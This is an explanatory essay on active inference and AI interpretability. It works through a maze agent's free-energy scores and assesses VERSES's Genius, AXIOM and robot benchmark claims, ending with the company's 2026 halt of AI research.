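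The same kinds of table can describe larger problems. *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2017) stacked them in levels to simulate an agent reading. The agent chose where to look next to work out what was written.

### Updating beliefs

When an observation arrives, the agent updates its beliefs about the hidden states. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. Active inference reaches it by another route, which is to look for the belief with the lowest variational free energy:

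F = average of [ln q(state) − ln p(state, observation)]

Here q is a candidate belief, and the average is weighted by q. The term p(state, observation) is the model's probability that the state and the observation occur together, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The loan model shows how this works. Its joint probabilities for a missed payment are 0.06 with a default and 0.135 with repayment. For an applicant with a missed payment, three candidate beliefs give:

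| Believed risk of default | F |
|---|---|
| 10% (the prior) | 1.76 |
| 31% | 1.63 |
| 50% | 1.71 |

The lowest value is at 31%, the same answer that Bayes' rule gave. With only two possible states, Bayes' rule is quicker. But in a large model, where a computer can't calculate the exact answer, it can still compare simpler candidate beliefs and keep the one with the lowest free energy.

### Scoring a plan

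To choose what to do, the agent predicts the observations that each plan would bring and gives the plan a score, its expected free energy. Lower is better:

G = − expected log preference − expected information gain

The preference part turns each figure in table C into a penalty by taking its negative logarithm. The penalty is 0.22 (−ln 0.80) for a reward, 1.90 for a neutral outcome and 3.00 for a loss. Information gain measures how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. Going from even odds to certainty is a gain of ln 2, or 0.69.

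If the plan is to go left and stay, then at each step the agent expects a reward or a loss with equal probability, for an average penalty of 1.61. The first outcome also reveals where the reward is, and this information reduces the plan's total penalty by 0.69. The second outcome adds no new information.

Now suppose the plan is to read the cue and go where it points. Reading the cue is a neutral outcome with a penalty of 1.90, but it reveals where the reward is, so the second step is certain to bring the reward, with a penalty of 0.22.

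| Plan | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 2.53 |
| Read a reliable cue, then go where it points | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.43 |
| Read a useless cue, then guess | 1.90 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 2.81 |

(The last score comes from unrounded figures.)

The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G). This value is 0.24 for reading the reliable cue and 0.08 for going left at once, so an agent choosing between these two plans reads the cue 75% of the time. If the cue is useless, the value for reading it drops to 0.06, and the agent goes left at once 57% of the time.

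Van Oostrum and colleagues show that the same score can be written another way:

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how much the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. When the agent first enters the left arm, the risk is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.80) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05), or 0.92. The ambiguity is zero, because the position of the reward fixes the outcome. The earlier formula gives the same total, 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. A useless arrow is ambiguous, because it would look random even to someone who knew where the reward was.

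The score of 1.43 depends on letting the second move vary with the cue. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues developed this kind of planning in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) because most active inference programs at the time compared fixed sequences of moves. The fixed plan "read the cue, then go left regardless" scores 2.81, the same as if the cue were useless, so an agent limited to fixed plans would prefer to go left at once even though the cue is perfect.

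Such an agent can still do reasonably well because it replans after every observation. In the maze used by van Oostrum and colleagues, which has fixed plans and milder preferences, the agent's most likely first move is to the cue. But the probabilities in their table of plans add up to only about 30% for that move, against 27% for each arm. Once the cue points right, going right becomes the most likely move.

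### What an auditor can read off

An auditor who has the four tables can reproduce every figure above with a calculator, so the maze agent has readable parts and traceable steps. The separate terms also help to rule out false explanations. The agent read the cue because doing so replaces a gamble in the second step with a certain reward. The score also rewards information, but curiosity doesn't explain the choice, because all three plans in the table earn the same 0.69 for information. The agent finds out where the reward is in every case. If the designer deleted the information term, every score would rise by 0.69 and the agent would still choose the reliable cue 75% of the time.

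The tables also let the auditor predict what a change will do. Suppose the cue is right only a fraction r of the time. The plan to follow it then scores:

G = 1.90 − 0.69 + 0.22 × r + 3.00 × (1 − r)

This equals 2.53, the score for going left, when r is about 0.60. So the agent will still prefer to read a replacement cue that is right 70% of the time, but not one that is right 55% of the time.

The 75% is how often the agent will choose a plan, and it depends on which plans the designer allowed. Adding the mirror-image plan, "go right and stay", lowers it to 60%. Because the choice is partly random, nobody can reproduce the decision unless the record also includes the random draw.

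### The argument of Albarracin and colleagues

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, argue that active inference offers this kind of openness in general. Their argument has three premises:

- The factors in an agent's generative model have explicit labels, so people can read each factor's contribution off the structure of the model.
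- People have direct access to the agent's beliefs and to the way it updates them.
- The agent represents its own uncertainty, which most machine learning systems fail to do.

They conclude that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", at least "at one level". They say that a user "fluent in the operation of such models" could audit the system, but a refused loan applicant would probably still need someone to explain it. To help with that, they also propose that the agent monitor and report on its own reasoning, which is a separate design with its own difficulties.

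The paper proposes a design but does not build it or measure how well people understand it. All seven authors, including Friston, list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops active inference software, and VERSES supported the paper's open-access publication. The company makes similar claims for its products. Its *R&D Overview* promises models built from explicit labels, which make decisions "auditable by design". Its *Smarter by Nature* criticises backpropagation, the usual method of calculating how each weight in a deep network should change during training. It lists as faults a lack of measured uncertainty, a need for large amounts of data, sensitivity to noise and dependence on particular hardware. All this is a good reason to test each premise, though it does not make the argument wrong.

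Friston, who is also chief scientist at VERSES, makes a different case against language models in the company's interview *Karl's Corner* (2025). He argues that an agent has to choose between actions, including ones that would give it useful information, so it needs a model of what its actions will lead to. A language model predicts what comes next but has no control over it. To be an agent, he says, it would have to choose whom to listen to and write the prompts itself. He adds that any system in an unpredictable setting needs to represent and store its uncertainty.

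The point about control depends on the program around the language model. In Imbue's method for the ARC puzzles, Gemini writes code and then revises it, so its output affects what it works on next. Friston could reply that Gemini still has no separate table of what its actions do. That is true, and this difference matters more to an auditor, since anyone can open table B of the maze agent. But whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether people can follow its decisions, since the lender's one-line rule has no agency and is the easiest of the three loan systems to read.

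The maze agent is also readable because of its tables, not because it minimises free energy. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) prove that when an agent gathers information and then commits to a choice, minimising expected free energy leads to the same decisions as a conventional planner that receives a bonus for information. A conventional planner with the same tables would therefore be just as transparent. If the three premises hold, they support explicit probabilistic models in general but give no special reason to choose active inference.

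### Whether the labels are true

The labels in the maze are reliable because a person wrote the tables and knew what each state stood for. Labels are less reliable when an agent learns its tables from experience.

The learning rule is easy to follow. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the cue is reliable. For the case where the reward is on the left, it starts with a count of 1 for "arrow points left" and 1 for "arrow points right", so each has a probability of 50%. In its next run the arrow points left, and the agent finishes 75% sure that the reward was on the left. It adds 0.75 to the first count, which raises the probability of "arrow points left" in that case to 1.75/2.75, or 64%. An auditor can see from the counts both the estimate and how little evidence there is for it.

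However, the counts do not determine what the hidden states should be called. If an agent starts with two unnamed hidden states, 1 and 2, and learns everything else, swapping 1 and 2 in every table would not change its predictions or choices. So a person who calls state 1 "reward on the left" is proposing a theory about it, much as researchers do when they label a feature in a deep network. McDermott's advice to try a meaningless name applies to both.

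There is evidence that useful models can be inaccurate. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, simulated a simple bacterium that had to learn about its surroundings while moving through them. Agents that pursued only their goal could get stuck, because a poor early model led them to poor places where they collected data that confirmed the model. Agents that sought only information learned accurate models, but spent effort on details they didn't need. Agents that used the full active inference score learned small models and behaved well. But those models systematically misrepresented the environment, and Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the models worked partly because of these inaccuracies.

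Although this result is good for a bacterium, it makes an auditor's job harder, because an agent's success no longer shows that its states are labelled correctly. For example, a lending agent might make profitable decisions using a learned state that someone named "unstable income", even if that state tracked something else, such as the applicant's age.

Supporters' partial answer is to keep people in charge of the vocabulary. VERSES describes active inference as a way to build existing expert knowledge into a system, and Albarracin and colleagues hope to use standard descriptions of entities and processes that an IEEE working group is developing. A shared vocabulary would stop two companies from using "income" in different senses, but it could not guarantee that the probabilities an agent learns for a state fit the state's name. Someone would still have to check that with the test for readable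 parts, as with any other system.

### Whether the beliefs are accurate

People do have direct access to the agent's beliefs. In the maze those beliefs are also exact, because the reward has only two possible positions. With many hidden facts, the number of combinations becomes enormous, and a program cannot always avoid working through them. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general networks of probabilities is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even guaranteeing an approximate answer is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and inference stays easy in some simple structures, such as chains and trees.

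Large agents therefore rely on approximations. The usual one, the mean-field approximation, gives each hidden fact its own probability and treats the facts as independent. Friston and colleagues used it in their reading simulation, treating beliefs about different levels and different moments as separate.

Suppose, for example, that a lender knows an applicant missed exactly one of two payments, either the rent or the phone bill, with equal chance. The right belief gives each a 50% chance and allows only one to have been missed. A mean-field belief can't express that link. If it gives each payment 50%, it implies a 25% chance that she missed both, which the model rules out, and the free energy becomes infinite. The mean-field belief with the lowest free energy gives one payment 100% and the other 0%, so the agent might become certain that she missed the rent, or just as certain that she missed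 the phone bill.

An auditor who looked up the agent's belief would find certainty where there should be even odds. The belief is easy to read, and the agent used it to decide, so an explanation based on it would be faithful. But the belief fails the requirement of stated uncertainty, because across many such applicants the agent would be right only half the time.

Approximations can also change a plan's score. Van Oostrum and colleagues describe a common shortcut that scores each time step separately. Under this shortcut, an agent that plans to go left and stay gets credit at both steps for discovering where the reward is, although it learns nothing from the second look. This lowers the plan's score from 2.53 to 1.83. Someone who had the four tables would still need to know about the shortcut to reproduce that figure.

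VERSES argues in its *R&D Overview* that the many researchers who think fully Bayesian systems cannot scale are wrongly assuming that a large Bayesian model must copy the structure of a deep network and learn through the same slow, gradient-based training. The company says it is developing modular models that learn quickly without gradients, and its game-playing system AXIOM tests that claim. Faster learning would make larger explicit models practical, but it would not by itself make their approximate beliefs more accurate. Someone would still need to compare those beliefs with exact answers on small problems and with recorded outcomes on large ones.

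Deep networks can be well calibrated too, so the premise about uncertainty also overstates the advantage of explicit models over other machine learning. What explicit models do offer is that they attach each probability to a named fact about the world.

### Too many plans to score

With four possible moves at each step, there are 16 fixed plans of two steps and more than a million of ten steps. The problem grows further if later moves can depend on observations. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the score of a move is its penalty, minus its information gain, plus the average score of the moves that could follow. To calculate this score, the agent has to search a tree that branches at every action and again at every possible observation. If each of the four moves can lead to two observations, ten steps produce more than a billion branches.

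Other agents add further layers to the search. The same paper describes a search that alternates between the agent's own moves and a partner's, with possible observations for both. According to Cooper and Velasquez, exact planning under uncertainty of this general kind is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than those in NP.

Friston and colleagues reply in their 2020 paper that the agent doesn't need to search the whole tree and can follow only the paths that are reasonably probable, given what it believes. This can save a great deal of work, but *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) points out that the agent may miss a preferred outcome further along a branch it has abandoned. In the paper's example, the program stops following a branch when the probability of taking the next action falls below 1 in 16.

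Cutting branches early affects explanations as well as performance. Suppose a lending agent could have asked an applicant for a payslip and later approved the loan, but it cut that branch early and refused her. It refused her because it never finished scoring the alternative, but a comparison of the final scores would suggest that refusal was the best plan. An auditor can discover this only if the record includes the cut branches and the rule the program used to cut them. In a search with a billion branches, a complete record would be too long to read without tools.

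### Neural networks inside the model

Explicit tables are also impractical for raw data. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so no designer can write a row of table A for each one. Researchers have therefore developed deep active inference, which keeps the overall method but uses neural networks for some of its parts.

Friston and colleagues themselves describe one such option in *Sophisticated Inference*. A network can learn to go straight from an observation to a belief, instead of searching for the belief with the lowest free energy each time. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examines agents in which a network called a critic estimates the expected free energy, so that the agent doesn't have to search a tree of plans. What an auditor loses depends on which part the network replaces:

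| Part that a network replaces | What remains readable | What becomes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | The belief about a named state | Why the agent expects a particular image in that state |
| Belief updating | The belief itself | How the observation led to it |
| Scoring of plans | The score | How much of it comes from preferences and how much from information |

In the maze, an auditor could see from the separate terms that curiosity did not explain the choice, but could not check this if a critic returned only "1.43". If the networks also learn the hidden states, people have to work out what those states mean, as they would with any other deep network.

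Albarracin and colleagues accept some mixing of this kind, and suggest that large language models could put an agent's beliefs into words. A designer could also use the network only for perception and leave the rest to explicit tables, but the network's errors, such as misreading a payslip, would still be hard to trace. How transparent the system remains depends on how much of the decision happens outside the networks, and an auditor can't learn that from the label "active inference".

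### The dispute over expected free energy

Even when people can read an agent's score in full, they may ask why it is the right one. Friston and colleagues say it can be derived from first principles. On this view, an agent should minimise free energy now by updating its beliefs, and choose actions that minimise the free energy it expects in the future. Curiosity then follows from the mathematics, so a designer doesn't have to add it separately.

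Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) checked this derivation in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and disagreed with it. Variational free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs far from where they started, which discourages an agent from reading too much into its data. When Millidge and colleagues extended the formula to future observations in what they consider the natural way, the penalty remained, so an agent that used the result would avoid information where it could. They show that the standard score, which rewards gaining information, equals their version minus the expected information gain. They conclude that the information term is in the score "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy.

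This dispute makes no difference in the maze, because every plan in the table provides the same amount of information. It matters when some information has no practical use. Suppose the agent has one move left and can either try the left arm or read a sign that gives the colour of a distant wall, which is equally likely to be any of four colours. Reading the sign is a neutral outcome, which adds 1.90 to the score, but the information it provides subtracts ln 4, or 1.39, leaving 0.51. Trying the arm scores 0.92. Lower scores are better, so the agent prefers the sign by 60% to 40%. Without the information term, it would prefer the arm by 57% to 43%. A lending agent that scored its options this way might keep asking applicants for documents that had no bearing on their loans.

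Because the model is explicit, an auditor can find the cause of this behaviour, and a designer can fix it by removing the wall's colour from the hidden states. But they first have to decide that curiosity about walls is a fault, and a contested derivation is weak support for the view that it isn't one.

Supporters have offered several defences. One, set out in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), derives expected free energy from the physics of systems that settle into a steady state. Millidge and colleagues reply that this moves the question elsewhere, since the physical quantity the derivation starts from then needs its own justification. *Deconstructing deep active inference* explains that unless the link between the two free energies can be established, nobody can claim that an agent which minimises expected free energy also minimises variational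 free energy.

Millidge and colleagues consider the information term useful, so they propose a different score that keeps it. The new score is based on the gap between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. They think this gives the information term a clearer justification, but it also adds a preference for situations whose outcomes are harder to predict.

Cooper and Velasquez defend the standard score on more practical grounds. Designers who add a bonus for information usually have to adjust its weight for every task. Expected free energy measures preferences and information in the same units, so they argue that the weight is fixed at 1. In their experiments, this weight generally matched or beat planning without a bonus over the same number of steps. However, they list the best weight for reward in five environments, and it was 1 in only two of them. It was 0.5 in the other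 three, and in one of those they report that the agent explored too much.

Their version also takes rewards directly from the task instead of from a table of preferences like C. This avoids one hidden choice, but the weight of 1 is another, because it treats one unit of reward as equal to one unit of information. If a lender recorded its profits in cents instead of euros, every reward would become a hundred times larger relative to information, and the agent would gather less information before deciding.

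## Active inference systems tested against deep learning

The maze agent's designer knew exactly how the maze worked and could describe it in four small tables. Deep networks can learn tasks that nobody knows how to describe this way. Between December 2024 and July 2025, VERSES published several comparisons meant to show that active inference can compete with deep networks. The tasks range from a code-breaking game with known rules to video games that a program has to learn from the screen.

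### Breaking codes

In Mastermind, a player tries to guess a secret code, which is a row of colours. After each guess, the player learns how many colours are in the right position and how many are in the code but in the wrong position. VERSES used four positions and six colours, which allows 6⁴ = 1,296 codes.

Genius, the company's commercial software, gives each code a probability and rules out the ones that don't fit the feedback. Suppose the secret code is GYPO, where each letter is a colour, and the first guess is RGBY. G and Y are in the code but in other positions, so the feedback is two right colours and no right positions. 312 codes fit this feedback. If all codes were equally likely at first, the probability of each remaining code rises from 0.08% to 0.32%.

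VERSES AI's *VERSES Genius™ Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, “Mastermind”* (December 2024) reports the results of 100 games. Genius solved every code within the ten guesses allowed, taking about five minutes on a laptop at an estimated cost of $0.05. OpenAI's language model o1-preview solved 71, took 12.5 hours and cost $263. A few weeks later the company tested R1, a language model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. R1 solved 45 codes for $39, according to *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, and in one game it made the same wrong guess five times. Genius would not repeat a wrong guess, because it gives a code that has been ruled out a probability of zero.

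VERSES chose the game, ran the tests itself, and gave the two language models different instructions. The prompt for R1 explained that colours could repeat, but the published prompt for o1-preview did not. Language models have also improved so much since these tests that the scores of 71 and 45 are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

A more basic problem is that Mastermind does not need active inference. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a method that solves any code of this size in at most five guesses, and about 4.5 on average. Genius averaged 5.6. The comparison shows that a program with a correct model of a small game can beat a language model that has to reason in words, but not that active inference is a particularly good way to build such a program. A language model that can write and run code could also use Knuth's method.

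Mastermind works better as a demonstration of transparency. VERSES published a chart of how the probabilities of a few codes changed with each guess, and anyone could check them by listing the codes that remain possible. But this check is possible because the rules of Mastermind are completely known, and a lender has no equivalent rules for who defaults.

### How AXIOM represents a game

AXIOM, a later system from VERSES, has to work out the rules for itself. It learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without a neural network (Heins et al., 2025). It consists of four mixture models. A mixture model treats data as coming from several groups, called components, each with its own typical values.

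| Model | What its components represent | Most components allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Slot model | Objects on the screen | 32 |
| Identity model | Types of object | 32 |
| Transition model | Ways of moving | 500 |
| Recurrent model | Situations, with the movement and reward that go with them | 5,000 |

The slot model represents each pixel as five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. Pixels of a similar colour that are close together probably belong to the same object, so the model groups them. It then describes each object with ten numbers that give its position, velocity, colour, width and height, and how long it has been missing from the screen.

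The identity model then sorts the objects into types by their colour and size, so AXIOM does not have to learn about each object separately. If it has learned what happens when one falling rock hits the player, it can apply that to the next rock.

The transition model stores simple rules of motion, which any object can use. A ball that moves two pixels to the right in each frame follows the rule:

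next position = current position + 2

When the ball bounces off a wall, a different rule applies, with −2 in place of +2. Curved or complicated paths have to be pieced together from such rules.

AXIOM also has to predict when an object will switch from one rule to another, and it uses its recurrent model to do this. One component of this model might represent a ball near the right-hand wall, moving right, with no other object nearby, and record that the ball moves left next and the player scores nothing. Another might represent a ball reaching the bottom of the screen, where the player loses a point. To make a prediction, AXIOM finds the components that best match the current situation. Together, the components serve much the same purpose as table B in the maze, but nobody writes them in advance.

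### How it learns and plans

AXIOM begins with few components and adds more as it plays. For each new observation, it calculates how probable that observation is under every existing component. If the highest probability is below a threshold, it creates a new component. It therefore adds a new rule of motion after the first bounce, whereas a deep network would usually need many examples to adjust its weights.

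Every 500 frames, AXIOM looks for pairs of components in the recurrent model that it could merge. It keeps a merger only if the predictions of reward and movement get no worse by its own measure. If it only added components, it would end up with a long list of separate events. For example, it might predict a lost point when a ball lands at the bottom left or bottom right, but predict nothing about the middle. Merging those two components gives one that covers the whole bottom edge, including places where no ball has landed yet.

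Before each move, AXIOM considers 512 plans of 32 moves each. Some are random, and others favour moves that appeared in good plans earlier. It simulates each plan three times and gives it this score, where lower is better:

G = − sum over future steps of discount × (predicted reward + 0.1 × expected information gain)

The discount makes each step count 1% less than the one before. AXIOM makes the first move of the best plan, looks at the new screen, and plans again. (One equation in the paper gives the information gain the opposite sign, but the planning procedure adds it to the reward, as here.)

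The 0.1 is a choice by the designers, and is ten times smaller than the fixed weight of 1 that Cooper and Velasquez defended.

### Ten games

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep learning systems known for learning from relatively little data. Both use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from rewards. BBF learns which actions lead to high scores without building a model that predicts the game. DreamerV3 trains a neural network to predict the game and practises using those predictions.

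The researchers created ten games for the test, with help from a language model, and called the set Gameworld 10k. Players gain a point for a success and lose one for a failure. Each system played each game ten times from different random starts, for 10,000 steps each time. The table gives the average total reward. Its last column is for a version of AXIOM that ignores information gain.

| Game | Player's task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
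|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly between pipes | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | Hit a ball past an opponent | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | Catch falling bombs | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | Catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
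| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

In six games, AXIOM has the highest average of the three systems. It ties with BBF in Aviate and with DreamerV3 in Jump, and comes last in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as both other systems in every game, but this is inconsistent with their own figures.

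The leads in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are large and consistent. The lead in Impact is neither, because the averages differ by only 21 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 45 points for AXIOM and 83 for DreamerV3. The lead in Bounce is borderline.

The test also rewards learning quickly, because points lost early on count towards the total. When the researchers gave the deep networks 100,000 steps on Hunt and Gold, BBF eventually reached AXIOM's level in Hunt, but DreamerV3 still made no progress there. In Gold, both networks improved but levelled off below AXIOM. Learning in a tenth of the time could matter a great deal for a robot that breaks when it falls over, but less for a company that can simulate millions of games cheaply.

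AXIOM is much smaller than its rivals. It used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns), depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It is less clearly faster:

| Time per step, in milliseconds | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the model | 18 | 135 | 221 |
| Planning | 252 to 534 | none | 823 |
| Total | 270 to 552 | 135 | 1,044 |

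AXIOM takes about a seventh as long as BBF to learn from each frame, but it loses that advantage because it simulates so many plans. By these figures, AXIOM would take about an hour and a half to run 10,000 steps with 512 plans, and BBF would take less than 25 minutes. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Heins and colleagues say that both take about 30 minutes.

### Where the advantage came from

The version of AXIOM without information gain had a higher average than the full version in eight of the ten games. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, except in Cross and Drive. The version without information gain also beat both deep networks in nine games and fell behind only in Bounce.

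Heins and colleagues explain that the information term attracts the agent to events it doesn't yet understand. In many of these games, such events include collisions, which lower the score. For example, the agent has an incentive to run into several cars to learn more about them.

The agent without the information term scored −7 in Cross, better than DreamerV3, but only because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions. The same caution would be a serious mistake in a game with a larger reward on the far side. Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in games that are harder to explore.

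Without active inference's information term, AXIOM picks the plan with the best predicted reward, as a conventional planner would. This version still beat the deep networks in most games, so its advantage must come mainly from the model it plans with.

That model relies on built-in assumptions that a screen consists of separate objects, that each object moves in straight stretches, and that it interacts only with its nearest neighbour. When the researchers also fixed in advance how close two objects must be to affect each other, the average reward rose in nine games, but they had to tune that distance to the game.

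Merging components was important too. Without it, average reward fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. In both games the player moves freely around the screen, so a program that can't generalise from one place to another has to learn the same thing again in each place. But in Cross, AXIOM did better without merging. Once it had merged all the safe positions on the road into one familiar component, it had little to learn from reaching new ones and more to learn from the cars.

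VERSES designed both AXIOM and the games, and the two are closely matched. The games consist of single-coloured shapes that follow simple paths and rarely interact, as AXIOM assumes. Heins and colleagues concede that they built in these assumptions rather than having AXIOM learn them. They hope that later versions will learn their own, so that the approach can extend to Atari games or Minecraft. So far, the results show that an explicit model can learn much faster than deep networks when its designers know what kind of world it will face. A lender could not rely on such simple assumptions, because borrowers' behaviour is less regular.

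Independent checks would help, and Heins and colleagues have made the code public. GuruFocus' *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google's Top AI At “Gameworld 10k” Atari Challenge* reports that the firm Soothsayer Analytics validated the results, but a claim in an investment news feed is much weaker evidence than a published replication. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) builds on AXIOM's design but doesn't repeat the experiment.

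### Whether people can read AXIOM

Heins and colleagues present AXIOM as an interpretable system, and parts of it are interpretable. Anyone can compare an object's stored position and colour with the screen. They also plotted the components of the recurrent model on a picture of the game, coloured by the reward each one predicts. In Impact, a red patch at the bottom shows where AXIOM predicts the loss of a point if the player misses the ball. DreamerV3 has no part that someone could plot as directly.

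Some labels are less exact than they seem. The paper says that AXIOM represents an object's "shape", but it stores only width and height for this. It therefore represents a circle and a square of similar size almost identically, although a reader would expect "shape" to distinguish them. This may be why its performance held up when the researchers replaced all the squares with circles and triangles, a result they present as evidence of robustness.

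AXIOM also does not name the types and situations. It might store a component that applies when an object of type 3 is just above an object of type 1, and a person has to work out that this means a bomb over a bucket. Interpreting a component is easier than interpreting a unit in a deep network, because the component refers to positions and types that anyone can look up, but there can be up to 5,000 components to interpret.

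AXIOM's decision steps are harder to trace than its individual parts are to read. It simulates 512 plans of 32 moves three times each, so it predicts 49,152 future frames before every move, too many for a person to follow. A person can inspect the best plan to see what AXIOM predicted, and that record is faithful because it comes from the calculation that chose the move. Explaining why that plan beat the others also requires the scores of the rejected plans and the random choices that determined which plans AXIOM evaluated.

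AXIOM's uncertainty is also partly a design choice. The designers gave every rule of motion the same fixed spread, so the spread does not show how reliable a particular rule has been. AXIOM also uses the mean-field approximation, which can produce false certainty, as in the example of the rent and the phone bill. The researchers measured rewards but did not report whether events to which AXIOM assigned a probability of 80% happened 80% of the time.

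The best evidence that AXIOM is transparent is that researchers could correct a mistake it made. Halfway through training, they changed the colours of everything on the screen. AXIOM often did worse for a while, because its identity model classified the recoloured objects as new types and it had to relearn how they behaved. But since the researchers knew which stored numbers represented colour, they could make the identity model ignore colour and recognise objects by size alone. In the game Explode, this removed the drop in performance.

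The same repair did nothing in Hunt and Fruits. Rewards and obstacles have the same shape in Hunt, as do fruits and rocks in Fruits, so AXIOM could not tell them apart without colour. I think this failure is evidence that the model is readable. Anyone who knew what the numbers meant and had seen the game could have predicted whether the repair would work. Correctability requires that kind of prediction, which was not possible with the lender's network.

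This result is limited in two ways. The researchers caused the fault themselves, so they did not have to find it. And although BBF cannot be repaired in this way, it did not seem to need repair, since the new colours did not appear to affect its performance. Heins and colleagues suggest this was because BBF had learned so little by then.

The paper does not test whether these pictures and parts help anyone else. Researchers could show people the red and green patches, ask them to predict AXIOM's next move, and compare their answers with those of people who had only watched it play. The apartment-price experiments showed that people can do worse at spotting a model's mistakes when they can see how it works.

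### Atari games and household robots

In January 2025, VERSES also announced results on games it had not designed, saying that an agent built with Genius had matched or beaten leading deep learning systems at Atari video games. The usual test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. VERSES AI's *Mastering Atari Games with Natural Intelligence* describes a version of this test with a tenth of the data, on "several games". It reports that the agent trained for two hours and played more than one perfect game of Pong.

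VERSES AI's Genius was compared with IRIS, a deep learning system with 8 million parameters to Genius's 350,000, on Atari games including Pong, Boxing and Freeway, according to The Deep Dive's *Verses AI Genius Platform Outperforms Leading Algorithms In Atari 10K Challenge*. In *VERSES Genius™ Agent Outperforms Leading AI Algorithms at Major Industry Benchmark* (2025), the company called the results "preliminary" and the test its own "variant". It picked only a few of the 26 games and may have chosen ones that suit its system. Later that year, when its researchers wrote about AXIOM, they still listed Atari as a goal for future work.

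The robot results are more substantial because the researchers used an established benchmark and described their method in detail. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot with wheels and an arm on three household tasks. It had to tidy away five objects, move groceries in and out of a fridge, and set a table with a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge. Such long tasks are difficult because a small error in one step can make the next one impossible. For example, a robot that stops slightly too far from the fridge may not be able to reach the handle.

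The system works in levels. The top level is a small model with named states, such as whether the robot is at the pick-up location and whether it is holding the object. It uses these states to choose the next skill, such as moving or picking up. A second model handles failures. If the robot can't grasp an object from one direction, it tries another. At the bottom, a controller turns each goal into movements of the wheels and joints.

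Pezzato and colleagues report that this system beat the best previous methods on all three tasks without any training beforehand. The earlier methods had used deep reinforcement learning to train the individual skills. The new system needed no training partly because people wrote its states and skills by hand, and because the task provides each object's location and destination. The researchers used a standard algorithm called A*, rather than active inference, to find routes through the house, since the rooms don't change and the robot already knows where the objects are.

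The top level of this robot is a good example of readable decision-making. If the robot goes to the table without the bowl, an engineer can look up whether it believed it was holding the bowl, then look for the reason in the level below. But deep learning systems can have a readable top level too. Pezzato and colleagues mention an earlier system for the same tasks that used a classical planner to choose goals and trained networks to carry them out. As with AXIOM, the readability comes from named states that people supplied.

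### The end of VERSES's AI research

VERSES launched Genius commercially in the spring of 2025 and presented AXIOM soon afterwards. According to *VERSES Monthly Newsletter June 2025* (2025), the company planned to run such systems on billions of ordinary devices instead of in a few large data centres. Within months it was short of money. Headlines from late 2025 on VERSES AI's *Featured Content* page report staff cuts and a financing deal with a notional value of 14 million Canadian dollars and a first payment of only 700,000. BriefGlance's *VERSES AI Cuts Workforce in Half to Sharpen Focus on Core Markets* reports that one round of cuts removed about half of the workforce.

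In February 2026 the company appointed an interim chief executive, David Scott. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* describes a plan to sell to financial firms first, particularly for managing investment portfolios. It also describes a plan to apply AXIOM to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-3 would have been a stronger test than Gameworld, because people outside the company designed the games.

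On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. The board cited the company's limited capital, capital market conditions, the state of its products, and the time it would take to earn revenue from them. Scott said the company already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he arrived, and that four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed.

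Friston resigned as chief scientist, and the company gave no reason. The president and the chief technology officer also resigned, after disagreements with the board over issues including unpaid wages.

A company can run out of money for reasons unrelated to whether its method works, such as starting to sell too late, spending too much, or trying to raise money at a bad time. Three of the four reasons VERSES gave are about finance and timing. The failure also doesn't affect how readable the models are, since someone with the maze agent's four tables can still check every number in them.

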